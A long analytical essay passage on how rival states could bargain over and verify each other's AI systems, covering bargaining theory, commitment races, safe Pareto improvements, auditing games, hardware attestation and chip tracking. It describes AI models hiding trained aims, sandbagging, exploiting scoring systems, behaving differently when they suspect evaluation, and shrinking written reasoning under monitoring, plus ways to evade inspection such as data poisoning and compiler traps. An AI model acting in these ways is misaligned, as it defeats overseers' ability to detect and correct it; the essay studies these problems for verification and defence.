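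In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with the requirement that a party should not end up worse off when the possible deals become more favorable to it and the other party's best possible result stays the same. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, each could gain at most 1, so x = √(1 − x), and A gets about 0.62.

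The same change can have very different effects under the two rules. Suppose an outside constraint prevents A from getting more than 0.7. Nash's rule still gives A 0.67, because that split is still possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the most A could get, which has dropped from 1 to 0.7, so A's share falls to about 0.50. A would call this unfair, since nobody was proposing to give it more than 0.7. B could reply that A has less to give up than before.

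The parties could also maximize the sum of their utilities with equal weights, which gives A 0.75. This rule is attractive partly because they would choose the same plan whether they bargained before or after learning which of several situations they faced. But it violates Nash's third condition, as the example of the port and the dam showed.

| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | A's share if A would get 0.5 without a deal |
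|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Equal-weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A merged AI that maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities can carry out any of these splits if it has the right weights. At the first Nash point, a small increase in A's share adds 1 to A's utility for every 0.87 it takes from B's. The AI chooses that point if the weight on A, w, satisfies w = 0.87(1 − w), which makes w about 0.46. The parties therefore have to agree on a bargain before they can set the weights.

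Fixed weights still can't make a merged AI choose Dai's die roll. Slepnev suggested that the parties instead bargain over the odds of a lottery that sets the weights. For the die roll, A would get the larger weight with probability 0.9.

### Arming, threats and false aims

The last column of the table shows why each side would try to improve its fallback (what it can get without a deal) before negotiating. If A's fallback is d and B's is still 0, Nash's rule gives A a share of (2 + d)/3. Weapons that raise A's fallback by 0.3 raise its share by 0.1, even if A never uses them, so A gains by buying them if they cost less than 0.1. If B does the same, the two purchases may largely cancel out, leaving both sides with the expense and nearly the same shares as before.

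A can also gain by making B's fallback worse. Suppose A threatens to damage something else B owns, so that B would end up at −0.5 without a deal. Nash's rule then gives A 0.81 instead of 0.67. If carrying out the threat would also leave A at −0.1, A's share would still be 0.79. Under the equal-weighted sum, threats don't change the deal as long as both sides still prefer it to their fallback, but both sides have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

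The parties could agree to calculate the disagreement point as if nobody had made threats, but they would then have to decide what counts as a threat. Refusing to trade is usually a legitimate choice and bombing a port is not, but a naval exercise near the port is harder to classify. They could also use the balance of power on some earlier date, which would remove the reason to arm after that date but not the reason to arm before it.

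Nash's rule also rewards B for hiding how badly it needs a deal. B's utility curve makes it so averse to risk that it would accept a guaranteed quarter of the resource in place of an even chance of getting all of it, and such a party does poorly under Nash's rule. If B claims that its utility equals its share, the rule splits the resource equally, and B's true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

Inspecting B's AI might expose this lie, but B could first retrain the AI to value the resource the way B claims. The inspectors would then find an honest AI, and B's government would still get 0.71 by its own standards. A merger based on the AIs' current goals would therefore reward whichever party changed its AI's goals most cleverly before the merger.

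The parties may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of chicken. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −9. A coin flip to decide who swerves is worth 3 to each on average. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 without a deal and rejects the coin flip. Drivers also have a reason to pretend to be confident when they aren't.

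### Racing to commit

AI could make this worse, because a party that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this could lead to a race to commit first. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, since the other can only swerve or crash. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a demand it can't change, and will also want to make such demands itself.

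A party comes first in this race if the other side learns of its commitment in time to adapt to it, even if that party didn't act earlier. If neither side learns in time, both may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. With the numbers above, A might refuse to accept less than 0.67 while B refuses to accept less than 0.38. These demands add up to 1.05, a twentieth more than the whole resource, so both sides would lose everything even though each asked only for its share under a respectable theory of fairness.

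One objection is that an advanced AI would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early also pushes an AI to commit before thinking it through, so it may be much less wise when it binds itself than when it fights. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answered that people find it hard to bind themselves, like the toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI could alter its own code so that it would carry out such a threat. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and they matter less if rivals can see each other's commitments at once.

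Any delay in verification brings back the danger that both sides commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two demands conflict. But a rival who knew about the clause could safely demand more, so each side has a reason to leave it out.

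For similar reasons, an AI might refuse to inspect its rival. In the general model of bargaining that DiGiovanni describes, an agent can block itself from learning about the other's commitments, to show that committing early won't influence it. The other agent can do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to. Each side may therefore avoid inspection even when it would prevent a conflict.

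A commenter on DiGiovanni's model proposed softer commitments, under which each side punishes its rival in proportion to how far their demands overlap. If both sides demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, which is a small loss, but the losses grow quickly as the demands rise. If both demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%.

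*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally went further, arguing that an AI could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that a small overlap need not become a disaster.

### Making failure less costly

Rivals who can't agree on a split might still agree to make conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever they would have done otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer published the first formal theory of these improvements in 2021.

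In one version, described by DiGiovanni, two AIs make the demands they would have made anyway, but if those demands clash, they honor the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Unlike the die roll, this doesn't require them to agree in advance on who would win. They do have to agree on the simulator, and something still has to make the loser comply.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how it works in a version of chicken where one driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the other driver 8 and the conceder 0. Nobody would choose to concede, because swerving is always better. But if the drivers can bind themselves and pay each other, they can use the 8 points to improve the other outcomes. They agree what each combination of "dare" and "swerve" will lead to, then play a symbolic game in which each writes one of the two words on a piece of paper.

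| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If one driver writes "dare" and the other "swerve", for example, they carry out the concession, worth 8 in total, and divide it 5 to 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change either driver's preferences, so they have no reason to play differently. Neither does worse than before, however they would have played, and a clash leaves each of them 7 points better off than it used to. The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption.

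Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player, to see how often such improvements exist. The original method, in which the players give their delegates different goals, produced an improvement in about 6% of the games. Symbolic games did so in 9% without payments and 46% with them. But in most of the games where payments helped, only one player could gain. Random games aren't a sample of real disputes, and the method assumes that players can transfer any amount of utility without loss. States can pay each other, but they can't easily compensate each other for lost security.

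Ordinary chicken, without the extra option, has no improvement of this kind even with payments. The drivers could still gain by selling a contract to an outsider, in which they agree never to crash and to pay the outsider 24 points whenever both write "dare". Each driver would then end up with −9, the same as after a crash, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid both writing "dare". They keep the price of the contract in every case. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. It is hard to imagine an outsider rich enough to buy such a contract from two great powers and strong enough to collect.

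Even where an improvement exists, each side may demand more if conflict becomes less harmful, much as insured drivers may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore expects a party to join only if joining would not change the other side's demands. The parties may also prefer different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem on a smaller scale.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) try to deal with clashing demands through renegotiation. Each side submits a program that makes its usual demands. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes less damaging outcomes, and they accept one that both have proposed. Suppose A insists on half the influence over a future AI, while B insists on 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both would still try to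 seize control, but B would not trigger the device.

Under some assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each prefers to use such a program, and they avoid any outcome that is worse for both than every efficient deal. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutual destruction, which the parties would avoid if both would rather surrender than be destroyed. The guarantee is weaker in less extreme conflicts. It adds nothing in the worked example, where a side gets 0 whether it surrenders everything or there is no deal.

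An older idea is to give threats a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named such targets surrogate goals in 2017. A might design its AI to treat the burning of some worthless tokens as slightly worse than the loss of a power station. B would then threaten to burn the tokens instead, and if it carried out the threat, the power station would survive. B loses nothing, because A's AI is just as likely to give in as before.

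If A's AI sets its demands before it adopts the surrogate goal, B may suspect that A demanded more because it no longer had much to lose. Safety rules could also be an obstacle, since DiGiovanni notes that forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval may prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the AI can't reach any human, but this would need very careful wording because an AI with bad aims could try to use it too.

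### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

Safe Pareto improvements make failed bargaining less harmful, but some bargaining fails only because one side has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a case where the informed side can prove its strength but prefers not to.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and A offers B a share of it. A war would cost each side 0.1, and B would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.8 if it is strong. A weak B would therefore accept 0.2, but a strong B would accept no less than 0.7. A thinks B has a 10% chance of being strong. If A offers 0.2, it expects to get 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, compared with 0.3 if it offers 0.7. A therefore makes the low offer, and if B is strong they go to war.

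B could show inspectors that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that A could then attack. Because A would offer B only enough to prevent a war, B would gain nothing from the inspection and would risk the attack. Japan was in a similar position in 1904.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B's program reveals the information only if A's program is bound to respond in an agreed way. For example, A might commit to giving a strong B 0.8 and not exploiting the weak point. Both sides then do 0.1 better than in a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, with such programs, the players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least its guaranteed minimum, given what it knows.

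They also designed a program that does this without requiring an exact copy on the other side. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program and checks that the other side would both disclose its information and keep to the deal. With a small probability ε, the program stops checking and cooperates. A cheat can exploit this, but if ε is 0.01, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

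A rival that inspects the program could learn the secret from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each side put a copy of its AI in the same sealed computer, where the copies could read each other and report only their decisions. The computer would erase everything if a copy tried to send out anything else. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and AIs trained by different developers might not understand each other's commitments.

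The theorem also takes each side's strength and aims as given, so it doesn't cover a government that builds weapons or retrains its AI because it expects to disclose the results. It allows every efficient outcome above the minimums, so the parties still have to choose one. In the example, a strong B could get anything from 0.7 to 0.9.

### Is bargaining or enforcement harder?

Slepnev considered bargaining harder than enforcement. In Slepnev's view, AIs would have many ways to enforce a deal, and most of them would make the same set of deals possible. But people have repeatedly failed to find a fair way to choose among those deals, and the hardest part is defining exactly how bargaining differs from extortion.

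Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle, at least among people. Besides the waste in large companies, Dai mentioned academics, who often put publishing papers ahead of working on the most important problems. Dai thought this was mainly because universities can enforce an agreement to reward publications, but not one to reward important work. Dai also expected AIs to bargain better than people, perhaps because an AI that could examine its own utility function could use a formula like Nash's.

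Dai's examples are convincing about the present, when rivals often can't enforce even a deal they would both accept, but they are weaker evidence about a world in which AI has solved enforcement. Accurate utility functions would let two AIs calculate every solution in the table, but A would still prefer the one that gives it 0.75, and B would still prefer the one that gives A 0.62. The two sides would also still have a reason to arm first. Better enforcement could make bargaining harder, because a side that can bind itself to a deal can usually also bind itself to a demand. This is a reason for rivals to discuss the terms before either side has that power.

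## Can one side verify what the other side's AI is and will do?

Once A and B have settled on terms, each needs evidence that the other is keeping them. If the deal depends on how B's AI behaves, A has to learn what the model would do, especially when there is something to gain by betraying A. A also has to confirm that B is running the model A examined, and that B has no undeclared models or chips. But B will allow these checks only if they don't expose its secrets.

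### How often must inspectors catch a cheat?

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, B gets 2 if both sides keep the deal and 3 if it cheats while A cooperates. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability q, and that B then ends up with 0 because A stops cooperating too. Cheating is worth 3(1 − q) on average, so B does better by staying honest if

3(1 − q) < 2,

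which means that q has to be above one third. Inspectors who miss more than half of all cheating could still be good enough.

False alarms raise the bar. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest B with probability f, and the deal then collapses just as it would after real cheating. Honesty is now worth only 2(1 − f). If undetected cheating is worth T, B stays honest if

q > 1 − 2(1 − f)/T.

The table gives the detection rate that inspectors have to exceed.

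| Value of undetected cheating (T) | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 5 | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| 100 | 98% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

How good inspection must be depends much more on what B would gain by cheating than on false alarms. Mediocre inspection is enough if cheating would bring a modest advantage, but inspectors may have to catch nearly everything if it would win B the race for advanced AI.

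These figures also depend on detection leading to punishment. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that software can copy itself and so evade punishment. If copies of B's AI survive on machines that A can't find, and B therefore still gets 1 after inspectors catch it, the threshold in the simplest case rises from one third to one half. If B still gets 2, no detection rate will deter it. Detection that comes too late has the same effect, because B may already have used the forbidden model to get what it wanted. Harsher penalties lower the threshold, but they also make a false alarm more harmful to an honest state, which may then refuse to sign.

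### What would the model do?

The best evidence on whether inspectors can find hidden aims comes from auditing games, in which one team secretly trains a model to behave badly and other teams try to discover how. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a game with a model that exploited known biases in the system that scored its answers during training and had learned not to reveal this. Three of the four investigating teams found the hidden aim. The team that failed was the only one with no access to the training data, which is among the things B would least like to show A.

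In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could run many more games. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. One behavior, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, is the sort a rival government would worry about. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any of them was right.

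The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different texts outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the network's internal activity helped with some models, but never as much as the best tool that only looked at outputs. This weakens the idea that access to an AI's weights lets a rival read its intentions.

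Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the easiest group, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. With the hardest, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. By the formula above, a detection rate of 58% would deter B as long as undetected cheating was worth less than about 4.8, but a rate of 22% wouldn't deter B even if it was worth only 3. A government with something to hide would try to make its model resemble the hardest group.

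The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that always makes ten guesses would make ten false accusations against an honest model. One of the tools, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have. The agent succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool, which was worse than without it.

The results might be too pessimistic, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and a government could use stronger agents and investigate for much longer. They might also be too optimistic, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow additions to a finished model may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops throughout training.

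### Teaching a model to report on itself

A newer method is meant to make a suspect model describe its own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behavior. They then trained a single small add-on that made every copy describe its own behavior when asked. They attached the add-on to copies they had not used to train it and asked the same questions.

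The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool. The add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. In a separate test on models of different sizes, it described hidden behaviors correctly 37.7% of the time for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest, so the method may improve as models grow.

The add-on has two weaknesses that would be serious between rivals. When Shenoy and colleagues put a behavior into the base model before training the add-on, the model reported it only 8–10% of the time, compared with 22–26% when they put it in afterward. B could therefore hide a behavior more easily by building it in before the add-on is trained. The add-on also did poorly at revealing underlying aims. A model that had learned to exploit its scoring system in 52 ways reported 16 of them, but never reported that it was trying to get a high score. A treaty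 partner would care most about the aim, because it determines what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on two models that deliberately underperform, as a state's AI might do to hide that it exceeds an agreed limit. In an earlier auditing game, ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, the two models described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but models without this behavior also did so in 15.8% of theirs. If A based its verdict on a single answer, a false alarm rate of 15.8% would raise the detection rate needed to deter B to about 44%, so 33.0% would be too low. A would do better to collect hundreds of answers and measure how often they describe underperformance. But it would need to know how often this happens with comparable models that don't deliberately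 underperform, and B's model may have no close equivalent.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same under inspection as it would elsewhere, and this assumption has become weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技.

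A test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. People may pay their taxes because they expect random audits, and a model that always suspected a test might always behave well. The danger is that a model can tell inspections from real work and behaves differently in each. To judge this danger, A would need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use and whether the suspicion changes what it does.

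There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, which would make an audit misleading, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

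Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing steps, could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior would require long reasoning or is hard to conceal.

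A could rely less on staged tests and more on random samples of the actual work B's AI does. A would then need to know that the samples were genuine and came from the right model.

### Is it the same model?

Showing that two models are identical is much easier than predicting what either will do. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. A can therefore record the fingerprint of the model it examined, without keeping a copy of the model, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model B is running.

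B could simply send the old fingerprint while running something else, so the fingerprint has to come from hardware that B can't control. Many recent processors have a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use it for attestation as follows:

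1. A sends a fresh random number.
2. The sealed area computes the fingerprint of the model it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. A checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the fingerprint with the one it recorded.

The random number prevents B from replaying an old answer. Duddu and He also have the hardware sign a record that ties each output to the model, the instructions and the input that produced it. Including the instructions matters because an approved model can behave very differently under different ones. One of the problems with program equilibrium was that B could swap its program after A had read it. A can prevent this by demanding such a record before each joint action.

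The method requires little computation. Fingerprinting models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute, as a one-time step at startup. After that, attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time. Leading models are far larger, but fingerprinting them still takes very little computation compared with training or running them.

A has to trust the chip. Duddu and He assume that the manufacturer is honest, and leave aside attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. But B owns the machines and can take them apart in its own laboratories. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this technique to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

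From what is public, the cryptographic results of autumn 2026 don't seem to break these tools. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old standard for encrypting and signing data. Fingerprints don't use RSA, and Intel's and Nvidia's attestation systems use newer kinds of signature. Anthropic and OpenAI have found other, unpublished weaknesses. They said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to these findings, so outsiders can't yet judge whether any affect attestation. A treaty meant to last for decades should let its members replace the signature method.

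Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that provide it.

### What else is B running?

Finding hidden systems mostly means finding chips, because B can store a model almost anywhere but needs thousands of chips to train or run a leading one at scale. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the chips, whereas a hidden data center may be hard to spot and several small ones can work together on one training run.

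Inspectors could already visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Future chips could report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds has to be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But B could fake the location by extracting the chip's secret key and using it to answer from a different machine.

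Inspectors also have to check what the known chips are doing, and one way is to account for their time. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run that breaks the training cap of 10²⁷ operations needs about 700 million chip-hours. A data center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If B can prove what the chips did for 80% of that time, the remaining 175 million hours are only a quarter of what the run needs. But four such data centers would together have enough unexplained time, so inspectors have to add it up across the whole country.

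To prove what the chips did, B could let inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. The inspectors would need a data center that both sides trust with B's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another method doesn't require inspectors to see the code. They could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips, but only slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger flow of data that chips would need to exchange in a big training run. This would take only small changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access to the site.

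Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They designed the layers to be largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it can detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Differences between the declared work and the chips' own records | Simple versions are common, but versions that rivals could trust pose unsolved problems and may require new chips |
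| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match what the owner declared | Some could fit existing chips, while the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure things like power use | More computation than the owner declared | Both the sensors and the methods of analysis need more research |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that staff know about | States could start soon, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
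| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | States could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the first three layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Their most encouraging estimate was that in less than two years engineers could probably design and test a secure processor that attaches to existing chips, one form of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier. States that needed to verify an agreement next month would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies.

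Several weak layers can still provide strong detection together. If each of the six independently caught a violation 20% of the time, together they would catch 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. But if each also had a 5% chance of falsely flagging an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. With false alarms that frequent, deterring B requires a 51% chance of detection if undetected cheating is worth 3, and 85% if it is worth 10, so the six layers would deter B only in the first case. States could reduce the damage from false alarms by treating a single alarm as a reason to look more closely, if they have time.

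Counting chips works best against large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a stolen or copied model could do harm while running on far fewer. Ngo's point about copying is hardest to answer here, because inspectors who find a forbidden model can never be sure they have found every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centers so well that a model's weights can't leave, and closely monitoring everything the model does inside. This could work if inspectors arrive before any copy has left.

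### A judge that sees both sides' secrets

A more thorough inspection requires B to reveal more. B's training data would help A's auditors find hidden aims in its AI, and its code would let them check whether a run was legal, but either could also help A catch up. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

Cryptographers have a partial solution called secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute an answer from their secrets without revealing those secrets to each other. The guarantee is mathematical, but the parties have to express their question as an exact calculation. That is easy for "Did this run exceed 10²⁷ operations?" but not for "Does this training data teach the model to favor B?" The parties could use the same method to run a language model that understands the second question.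 However, Duddu and He cite a system that needs about five minutes for each word or part of a word, even with a small model, so a thousand-word answer would take at least three and a half days.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party instead. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safily, but the company doesn't want to show its code. The two agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, what it may read, and the only outputs it may give, "YES" and "NO". The model then reads the agreed material and gives the regulator only its answer.

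Rivals could use the same arrangement. B would load its model, training data and records into a sealed computer, where the judge would examine them and report only whether B had broken the treaty. The judge would have the training data that made such a difference in the auditing game, but A would not see it. Attestation would have to show that the records were genuine, because forged records would lead to the wrong verdict.

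Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The judge must keep no memory of what it reads, so it can't pass secrets on later. Information must flow only along routes that both sides have approved and can check. The judge must also be honest and capable enough for the task. They acknowledge that current technology only partly meets these conditions, and that the result is weaker than a cryptographic proof because it depends on how a model behaves.

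Their own test used a weak judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points on a graph must have different colors. When the model approved a solution, it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. A treaty inspector that made this error as often would accuse most honest states of cheating. The model came out in 2024, and current ones are far better at such tasks. But even that model did better when it wrote a program to check the answer, which suggests that a judge should use exact calculations wherever it can.

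Duddu and He built a working version with small open-weight models that could answer in full sentences. Without special protection, two of their three models revealed protected details in nearly every attempt to extract them by questioning. Further training, combined with a second model that checked and rewrote the answers, reduced leaks to between 0% and 5%. One leak in twenty attempts would be far too many for military secrets, so a judge between rivals should give only fixed answers.

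Even fixed answers can reveal a lot if A may ask many questions. Each "YES" or "NO" can cut the number of possibilities in half, so twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one possibility from about a million. So A and B would have to agree in advance on the questions and on how often the judge may answer them.

They would also have to audit the judge, which should be easier than auditing B's own AI because neither side needs to keep anything about the judge secret. Both can study its weights, its training data and every step of its construction.

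## Can both sides trust the way a shared AI was built?

A and B can both watch engineers build the shared AI, whether it is a judge, an enforcer or a merged successor. Dai expected this to be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running, and it helps that neither side has to keep the shared AI secret from the other. But A can watch a neural network being trained and still not fully understand the process, because nobody does. How far Dai's claim is true depends on the stage of the work.

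### Data that nobody can read

A large language model learns from more text than any team of people could read. Someone who controls part of that text can plant a behavior that stays hidden until it matters. Current audits may miss it, as they often missed hidden behaviors in AuditBench.

Reading a sample of the data doesn't help much. Suppose there are ten billion documents and B has altered 1,000 of them. If A's experts read a million documents at random, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing an altered one, and they would still have to recognize it as altered. An AI could read all ten billion, but it would also need to know what to look for.

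A and B could instead control which material is used to build the AI. Each could have the right to reject any source without giving a reason, and both could keep a fingerprint of every approved file so that they can detect any later change. They would lose some useful material, because an enforcer has to know a lot about both countries and each side will be most suspicious of what the other supplies on that subject.

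### Clean code and dirty tools

The training code is far shorter than the data, and engineers from both sides can read every line. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why this isn't enough. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that the machine runs. Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, hid a trap in a compiler in three steps:

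1. He changed the compiler so that when it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, so that when the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both changes.
3. He translated this source code once, installed the resulting compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

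The source code of both programs was now clean, but the trap came back every time someone used the installed compiler to compile a new one. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't write entirely yourself. He also warned that such traps are harder to find the closer they are to the hardware.

A good defense against this attack is a test devised by David A. Wheeler and described in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (van Wyk, 2005). The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trap, the final result should match it bit for bit, because two compilers that follow the same source code should produce the same output. A trap would show up as a difference unless the unrelated compiler had the same trap. Rivals are well placed to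 run this test, since each can bring a compiler that the other had no part in making.

A match proves only that the machine follows the source code, and source code can mislead its readers. A comment on *Constructability*, an essay about building advanced AI as readable code, mentions the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. B's best programmers would be at least as good at this as the contestants.

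### Chips that neither side trusts

Chips are the lowest level of the system. Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only how the factory treats the silicon. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. By Cankaya's account, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades, without success, to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust.

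Cankaya's team therefore tries to do without trusted chips. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, copies the light in a fiber-optic cable and contains no circuits that anyone could tamper with. With splitters on the cables, A and B can each use their own device to check the traffic in and out of a data center and can watch what the other's device sends.

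Some steps need random numbers that neither side can predict. For these, each side picks a secret number and publishes that number's fingerprint, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can steer the result, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's.

So far, the team has tested the design only in simulation. The design is much better at stopping secrets from leaving than at stopping hidden instructions from coming in, and with a shared AI, A has more to fear from instructions B might slip in than from leaked secrets. But a training run is easier to protect than a public service with millions of users, because once the data is loaded, A and B could disconnect the data center from the outside world until the run ends.

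### Running the training twice

If A can't be sure of the chips, it can check what they computed. Suppose A and B fix the data, the code and the random numbers in advance, and record a fingerprint of the model at 1,000 points during training. A can load the model saved at one point, repeat the training up to the next point and compare fingerprints. An outside country could also do this check years later, using the saved models, the fingerprints and the approved data and code.

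Spot checks catch widespread tampering. If B interfered with 60 of the 1,000 stretches and A repeats 50 at random, A has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 60. If B interfered with only one stretch, the chance is 5%. One altered stretch may be enough to plant a behavior, so A should repeat the whole run.

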